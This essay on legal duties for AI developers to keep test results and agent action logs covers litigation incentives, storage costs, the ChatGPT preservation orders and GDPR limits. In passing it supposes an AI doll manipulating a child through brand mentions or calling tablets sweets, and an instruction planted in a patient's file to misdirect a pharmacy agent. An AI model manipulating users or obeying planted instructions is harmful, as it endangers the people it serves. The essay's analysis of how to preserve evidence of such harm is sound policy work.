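A developer can avoid damaging test results by not running the test. The pre-release test that showed a 2% error rate was the pharmacy patient's best evidence of carelessness, so the developer's lawyers might well advise testing less next time.

Many companies have kept fewer records because of lawsuits. Sanchirico reports in *Detection Avoidance* that the railway company Union Pacific, which faced litigation over accidents at crossings, told its claims investigators that "no useful purpose is served by extensively documenting evidence". A consulting firm listed "carrying on a debate" among the "seven deadly sins of business email". The chip manufacturer Rambus held an annual "shred day", according to the lawyer for one of its opponents.

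None of these anecdotes measures how much a change in the burden of proof alters what a company records. They also come from a system in which damaging records mostly hurt the company that kept them. They make it more believable that companies respond to the incentive to delete, but they don't show whether companies would write more if the incentive were reversed.

The older examples may understate the problem for AI. Destroying paper was harder because companies had to get their employees to do it. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen laid off some of the people who handled its shredding, and the documents piled up. Employees might also keep private copies in case they needed to bargain with prosecutors. A server can delete logs automatically every 30 days, without relying on employees who might fall behind or keep copies.

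But people usually make records because they need them. Sanchirico points out that a team that avoids taking notes forgets what it agreed and has to redo work. Similarly, an AI developer will find it harder to improve its agent without tests or fix bugs without logs. This limits how much fear of lawsuits can discourage record-keeping, though a developer can still run a test, learn from it and delete the results.

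The German medical rule partly addresses the risk that developers will avoid testing for fear of bad results. If a court presumes that an unrecorded test never took place, and the jury may treat skipping it as careless, the developer gains much less by having no results. But this works only for tests that the developer should have run. Skipping an unusual test that no rule requires triggers no presumption, while running it can produce a bad result that hurts the developer in court. The rule could therefore lead developers to run the required tests and drop the exploratory ones, which may be the most likely to reveal an unexpected failure.

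A legislature could reduce this risk by barring claimants from using a voluntary test to prove carelessness if the developer fixed the fault or warned its customers before the injury. A developer that found the 2% error rate and released the agent without a warning would get no protection.

Developers may also write records with a future jury in mind. In a Supreme Court brief that Sanchirico quotes, an association of American defence lawyers said its members routinely recommend removing potentially incriminating language from clients' drafts. A developer could easily soften a test report in this way, changing "The agent garbled 2% of doses" to "dose accuracy was within the expected range".

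The best defence against careful wording is to require the report and the raw results, including each test prompt and the agent's answer. Action logs are less vulnerable because software writes them, but a developer can still choose what the software leaves out. For example, a log that recorded orders but not the prescriptions the agent read would look complete but be almost useless to the patient.

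### Developers that cannot pay

In the model, a company with $20 million in assets can lose at most $20 million in a lawsuit, even if the judgment is $500 million, so its records are worth only $160,000 a year under the presumption. If keeping them costs $2 million a year, it will delete them. A developer with the same chances of losing would need more than $250 million in assets before its records were worth more than they cost. A small company would probably have fewer logs and so lower costs, but it could still be better off risking bankruptcy. Raising r wouldn't help much, because the records would be worth only $240,000 a year even if a company without them always lost.

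An annual inspection with a modest fine would work better, because the developer would have to pay before it had injured anyone. Customers might also help. A pharmacy that could have to pay for a bankrupt developer's mistake has good reason to demand copies of the logs as they are made, although a small pharmacy may lack the bargaining power to get them.

Compulsory insurance is another possibility. If every developer of agents that handle medicines had to carry $500 million of cover, the insurer would face the large judgment that a small company could ignore. The insurer could charge more to insure a developer without logs, or refuse to insure it.

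## What would the records cost, and what would they do to privacy?

The model of a developer's decision assumed that keeping records costs $2 million a year. Very little of that would pay for storage.

### Storage

Suppose the pharmacy agent's developer handles a million orders a day, and each order leaves a 100-kilobyte log, enough for roughly 15,000 words of prompts, tool calls and results. The logs would total 100 gigabytes a day, or 36.5 terabytes a year. A developer that kept every log for three years would eventually hold 109.5 terabytes. At an assumed price of $25 per terabyte per month, storing them would cost about $33,000 a year, and a second copy elsewhere would double that.

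Agents that work for days produce more text, but the storage cost depends mostly on how the developer logs it. An agent that takes 2,000 steps and adds 5 kilobytes at each one produces 10 megabytes of new text. But the model often receives the whole history again at every step, and if the system saves that history each time, the log grows to 5 × (1 + 2 + … + 2,000) kilobytes, or about 10 gigabytes. Keeping the logs of a million such runs for a year costs $3,000 if the system saves each piece of text once, and $3 million if it saves the whole history at every step. If a developer tells a judge that logging would cost millions, the judge should ask which method the developer means.

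Old model versions are cheap to keep too. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A developer that replaced its model every month and kept each version for ten years would have 120 versions, or 240 terabytes. Storing them all would cost $72,000 a year. The developer would also have to keep the software that runs them. It would need expensive chips to run an old version, but only when an expert wanted to test it.

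### Engineers and lawyers

The best public evidence on the other costs comes from the copyright case over ChatGPT. In a brief of 23 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) argued that keeping every conversation for every product would take months of engineering time and require it to rebuild parts of its core data infrastructure. The dollar figures are redacted in the public version, but OpenAI reported having more than 60 billion conversation records. If each took up 10 kilobytes, they would fill 600 terabytes and cost $15,000 a month to store at the price assumed above, so storage was probably not the main problem.

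Searching the records was harder. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI keeps recent conversations in searchable tables for 30 days, then deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage. The company told the court it had no feasible way to search the whole collection for the newspapers' articles, even after decompressing it.

The pharmacy patient's search is much simpler because she wants one order, and the pharmacy knows its number and date. If the developer files its logs by order number, an employee could find hers in minutes. The credit deployment that Guda and colleagues describe worked this way, with a case number attached to every tool call. They argue that two of their controls also limit the cost of later audits, so some spending on records pays for itself.

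Removing personal details may also take little labour. In a declaration that the News Plaintiffs quote, an OpenAI engineer estimated that one engineer working at 20% capacity could strip them from 20 million conversations in three to four weeks. That is about four working days, plus computing costs that the public version doesn't include.

Legal disputes over records are expensive. By the plaintiffs' count, the dispute over OpenAI's training data and logs had led to at least fourteen motions, eleven hearings and six settlement conferences by July 2026. OpenAI said it had spent millions of dollars on discovery. Much of this money paid for arguments about access, and a missing-records presumption would add arguments about whether a log was complete. A rule that specified in advance what a log must contain would prevent some of these arguments.

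### Small firms and open weights

Engineering and security costs don't shrink in proportion to a company's sales. Suppose building and securing a logging system costs $300,000 a year. A developer with a million orders a day pays less than a tenth of a cent per order, while one with a thousand orders a day pays 82 cents. The small firm could reasonably complain that the rule protects its largest competitors.

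One way to limit the cost is to scale the duty to the risk. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies recommended logging for self-driving cars because crashes are frequent and often severe, and because a recorder adds little to the price of a car. A restaurant-booking agent might need only a list of its bookings. But company size is a poor measure of risk, because an agent that gets a dose wrong does as much damage whether its developer has three employees or thousands. A small developer of medical agents should probably still have to keep the log, perhaps with software rented from a larger company.

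Another reply is to limit the presumption to records the developer could feasibly have kept. Courts already make a similar allowance. According to OpenAI, the federal court in *Griffith v. TikTok* declined to punish TikTok for keeping its two-week deletion schedule. Changing the schedule would have cost millions of dollars and raised privacy and security concerns, and TikTok had offered a sample of the data.

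The weakness of this limit is that the developer knows far more than anyone else about what is feasible. OpenAI repeatedly told the court that it couldn't readily search its logs for the newspapers' content. The News Plaintiffs allege that it already had tools to search them, built for an internal project called Giraffe, and a collection of 78 million conversations with personal details removed. OpenAI disputes their account, MLex reported. Whoever is right, the plaintiffs needed two years and a second round of testimony from the same witness to make the allegation. The developer should therefore have to prove that a record was infeasible, and the court should let the claimant's expert examine the developer's evidence.

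Developers that publish their models' weights don't control the action logs, so they would be responsible only for missing test results. Keeping those results costs almost nothing, but running the tests can be expensive, and some developers could object that they have no customers to pay for them. A volunteer project should therefore have to produce results only from the tests that a careful project of its size would have run.

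### The talking doll

Sometimes the strongest objection to keeping a log is that it would invade someone's privacy. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies gave the example of a children's doll with AI that might manipulate a child by repeatedly mentioning certain brands. A log could prove this, but it would have to include recordings of the child's conversations, and the group thought that this intrusion outweighed any possible benefit. The group's answer to the risk of a stranger hacking into the doll was better security.

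The example works because an investigator can get the evidence without anyone recording a child, as long as the manufacturer keeps each model version and its test results. The investigator can buy the same doll, talk to it for a week and count the brands it mentions.

It works less well for a rare event. The group was writing in 2019, before toys could hold open-ended conversations using large language models. Suppose a doll tells one child, once, that some tablets are sweets. It may be impossible to reproduce that remark, and the child may be too young to report it reliably. A doll that stored its last day of conversation in its own memory, and let a parent save it after an accident, would preserve the evidence without sending recordings to the manufacturer. It would not help a parent who became suspicious a week later. That limitation seems acceptable because it avoids a permanent archive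 of recordings from children's bedrooms, and a court shouldn't presume anything against a manufacturer that made this choice.

### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

ChatGPT's users tell it things they would tell few people. The copyright case tested what happens when a court wants those conversations as evidence.

In January 2025 the newspapers asked Magistrate Judge Ona Wang to make OpenAI preserve its output logs. She refused to order "wholesale preservation" but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the conversations that users wanted deleted. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. By May it still hadn't told her whether it would preserve those conversations without an order, and the newspapers had given her figures suggesting it was deleting a significant number.

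Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May directed OpenAI to keep, from then on, all output logs that it would otherwise delete and to store them separately, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it. Wang's second *Order* (2025), three days later, denied OpenAI's request to reconsider but allowed it to ask again.

The first order made no distinction between customers, but the people with the least power to negotiate terms lost the most control over their data. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order affected people with Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, and businesses that used the models through OpenAI's programming interface (API). Wang clarified on 27 May that it did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, and OpenAI said that the education version was unaffected too. API customers with a zero data retention agreement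 were also unaffected, since OpenAI had none of their data to preserve.

### The objections and the judges' answers

In its May brief, OpenAI argued that users share household budgets, wedding vows and business plans with ChatGPT because they can delete them. One user, the company Spark Innovations, asked to intervene in the case to protect its trade secrets. The programmer Simon Willison thought OpenAI might also lose paying API customers to a competitor whose data retention promises no court had overridden.

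OpenAI also thought nearly all the conversations were irrelevant. The newspapers themselves estimated that only 0.006% of the data might matter to their claims. But if that share held across 60 billion records, 3.6 million conversations might be relevant.

The harder question was whether deleted conversations differed from the billions that OpenAI still had. If they didn't, the remaining conversations would be just as useful as evidence. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the preservation order on 26 June. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete conversations because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyrights, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

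OpenAI had offered to test this with two anonymous random samples, one of conversations it normally kept and one that mixed those with conversations it would normally have deleted. The idea was good, but mixing them would have hidden much of the difference. Suppose 60 in every million of the conversations it normally kept are relevant, and 120 in every million of those it would have deleted. If the second group makes up a tenth of the mixed sample, about 66 per million in that sample will be relevant, and a million conversations from each sample would not be enough to tell 66 from 60. A sample of only the conversations it would have deleted would have shown the difference clearly.

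In October the two sides agreed to end the order. According to *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, 2025), OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September, but it had to keep what it had already set aside. The agreement excluded conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and required OpenAI to keep preserving data from certain listed accounts.

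OpenAI said it still held some user data from April to September 2025 in a secure system that only a small, audited legal and security team could access. Conversations that users deleted that summer may therefore still be stored because of a lawsuit that didn't involve them.

### Twenty million conversations

The May order required OpenAI only to keep conversations. The next dispute was over handing them to the newspapers.

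The newspapers first asked for 120 million conversations. OpenAI proposed 20 million, with personal details removed. It drew them at random from December 2022 to November 2024 and left out business, education and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). At the newspapers' estimate of how often relevant conversations occur, a sample of that size would contain about 1,200 of them.

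OpenAI then refused to hand over the whole sample and offered to run searches itself and produce the results. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that under such offers, the other side can't check whether the search was complete or try a different one. In a November letter, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that Anthropic had volunteered 5 million unfiltered prompts and answers in a separate case, so no judge there had ruled on whether a company could be forced to do the same. The News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern "simply a pretext".

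Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs. She said it made little sense for the company to spend time and money removing personal details from the whole sample if it never meant to hand it over. Stein affirmed her ruling on 5 January 2026, finding that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs (MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026)).

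By then OpenAI had delivered the sample, but an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions in it. Wang put this at over a thousand per conversation and, according to the News Plaintiffs, called the result "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January. It also filled gaps in the sample, replacing the conversations it had deleted and another 731,402 after what it called a processing error.

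In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million more conversations, which Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, describe as recently discovered. Bloomberg Law noted that the conversations date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text. They may therefore be more revealing than the sample. Wang again required the removal of personal details, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). The July motion for sanctions followed. On 2 November, Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported that publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which can decide a claim without a trial.

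Sampling saves money and protects nearly everyone's privacy. It works for the newspapers because they want to know how often ChatGPT copied their articles, which they can estimate from a random sample. But the pharmacy patient needs the record of her own order. If that were one of 60 billion records, a random sample of 20 million would have a 1 in 3,000 chance of including it.

### What European law allows

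The exception for Europe in the October agreement reflects a conflict between keeping records and EU privacy law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need for their purpose (data minimisation) and to keep it in a form that identifies people no longer than that purpose requires (storage limitation). People can also demand that a company erase their data in many circumstances, such as when the company no longer needs it.

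Despite the GDPR's right to erasure, a company may refuse to erase data that EU or member-state law obliges it to process, or data that it needs to establish, exercise or defend a legal claim. An American court order is not an obligation under EU or member-state law, so OpenAI could not have relied on the first exception to keep a European user's deleted conversation, though it might have tried the second.

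Once the pharmacy reports on day 10 that a patient is in hospital, a claim is likely and the agent's developer can justify keeping her log. The developer will find it harder to show that it needs to keep a million other patients' orders for three years in case one of them sues. It has a respectable argument for doing so if its agent is known to garble doses, whereas a developer whose agent books restaurants has almost no argument for keeping every user's records. Prescriptions are also health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly, although the stricter rules also have an exception for legal claims.

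Without a statutory duty to keep logs, a developer would face the presumption if it deleted them and perhaps a data-protection fine if it kept them. This is a good reason to adopt the presumption only alongside such a duty. A law that specified which records to keep, and for how long, would put the developer under a legal obligation and remove most of the doubt about whether it may keep them.

The law could still require too much record-keeping. In 2014 the EU Court of Justice struck down a directive that required telecom companies to keep data about everyone's communications for between six months and two years. The directive covered people with no connection to any crime and gave no objective criteria for choosing the period. Those records were for the police, and a log that helps injured people sue is easier to justify. But a law that required every AI agent to log everything would invite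 the same challenge, so the legislature should specify which risky uses require logs and explain why the logs must be kept for the chosen period.

The GDPR also lets the patient ask for a copy of her personal data. If she needs the data for a legal claim, she can ask the developer to keep them even if it no longer needs them. But she has to ask before the 30 days are up.

If a developer deletes records at a user's request, the court shouldn't presume anything in that user's favour. But a third party can lose evidence through no fault of its own, for example when someone uses an agent to break into a company's network and then deletes the conversation. A presumption against the developer would still be unfair, because it did what the user, and possibly the law, required. However, the developer could have kept a bare list of the agent's actions, and a statute could require that for agents capable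 of serious harm.

### Promises to keep nothing

Many businesses pay for an assurance that nobody will store their data. Even without a zero data retention agreement, OpenAI removes API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days, the same period the pharmacy's developer uses. OpenAI told the court that *The New York Times* itself became a customer in June 2023, under an agreement that barred OpenAI from retaining some of the newspaper's data.

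A contract that forbids the developer to store prescriptions doesn't have to leave a patient without evidence, because the pharmacy can keep the log on its own computers, where the prescriptions already are. The contract should then say that the pharmacy keeps the log, and the presumption should apply to the pharmacy if the log is missing. If neither company keeps one, the presumption could fairly apply to both, because they agreed to leave the patient without proof and she wasn't a party to that agreement.

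Trade secrets are a reason to protect records in court more than a reason to delete them. A log of the pharmacy's agent may reveal the developer's system prompt or the pharmacy's prices, but a judge can restrict who reads it. Such restrictions can burden the other side. OpenAI let the newspapers inspect its training data only on laptops in a single room in San Francisco, and the newspapers complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week.

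A data breach is harder to guard against, because a judge can't keep hackers out. The longer the developer keeps its logs, the more patients a single breach exposes. The table assumes a million orders a day. It also assumes that half of injured patients connect their injury with the agent within six months, half of the rest within the next six months, and so on.

| Logs kept for | Orders exposed in a breach | Injured patients who complain before deletion | Yearly storage cost |
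|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 million | 11% | $900 |
| 6 months | 183 million | 50% | $5,500 |
| 1 year | 365 million | 75% | $11,000 |
| 3 years | 1.1 billion | 98% | $33,000 |

On these invented figures, extending retention from 30 days to a year saves the evidence of most injured patients. Extending it from one year to three saves the evidence of another 23% but triples the number of orders a thief could steal. Storage costs barely affect the choice.

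### Keeping less

A developer can reduce the risk to privacy by recording what the agent did without recording what people said. For the pharmacy, a useful entry would contain the order number, the time, the model version, the drug, the dose the agent read and the dose it ordered. That would show whether the agent turned 5 mg into 50 mg without storing the patient's message, in which she may have mentioned her depression or divorce.

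It wouldn't show why. If the patient's message was ambiguous, or somebody had planted an instruction in her file, the evidence of that would be gone, and perhaps also the proof that a careful developer would have prevented the error. Other cases would lose more. A log that showed only that an agent had agreed to a sponsorship at Davos wouldn't show whether its user had a fair chance to refuse, and a log of ChatGPT without its answers would be worthless to the newspapers. In the Hugging Face attack, the log would keep the agents' actions but lose their written reasoning, which is the main evidence of motive.

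The credit deployment removed personal data even earlier. Software extracted the required fields from each applicant's documents and passed only those to the model, as Guda and colleagues explain, so the rest never reached the model or its log. But if the software misread a document, the log would record the wrong figure, and an expert would need the original document to find the mistake.

Pseudonymised records replace names with codes, and the company keeps the list matching codes to names separately. This suits the patient, because a court can use the list to find her order. For the company that holds the list, the records are still personal data under the GDPR. Pseudonymisation can also leave identifying details in free text. OpenAI cited an earlier case over Google searches in which the judge worried about queries that paired a person's name with an abortion. Removing the account name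 from such a query would not protect the person named in it. Redacting every possible clue may ruin the evidence, as OpenAI's 19 billion redactions did. Full anonymisation would be worse for the patient than for the newspapers, because nobody could then tell which order was hers.

Encryption avoids that problem because it hides the whole log without removing anything from it. The developer could encrypt each order with a separate key and destroy the key when the retention period ended, which would make every copy unreadable, including those on backup tapes. But nobody could routinely search the encrypted logs for wrong doses, so a developer might miss a pattern it would otherwise have noticed and injure more people. It could count errors before encrypting each log, but it would find only the kinds of error it had thought to count. The rule would also have to treat a developer that lost a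 key as if it had lost the log.

A fixed expiry date limits the danger from all of these records, and the date can differ for each part. The developer could delete messages after six months and keep the doses for three years. A patient who complained in the second year could still prove that the agent changed her dose, though she would have lost the conversation that might explain it. Any complaint should pause deletion for that order, and the software should be able to do this without pausing it for every other order. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to build such controls before a court demands them.

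Having a third party keep the logs loses the least evidence. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies wanted logs kept so that no interested party could manipulate the data and the victim could get access to it. An independent company could hold the encrypted logs while the developer held the keys, so that neither could read a patient's order without the other. A judge could then require them to decrypt a single order together. A neutral custodian might also have run the newspapers' searches, which would have addressed their fear of an incomplete search without giving them 20 million conversations to read.

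But custody costs money, which again falls hardest on small developers, and it gives hackers another place to attack. Insurers, employers and divorcing spouses would soon subpoena a custodian that held three years of prescriptions, so the law would have to limit what the logs could be used for. And the custodian can only keep what the developer's software sends it.
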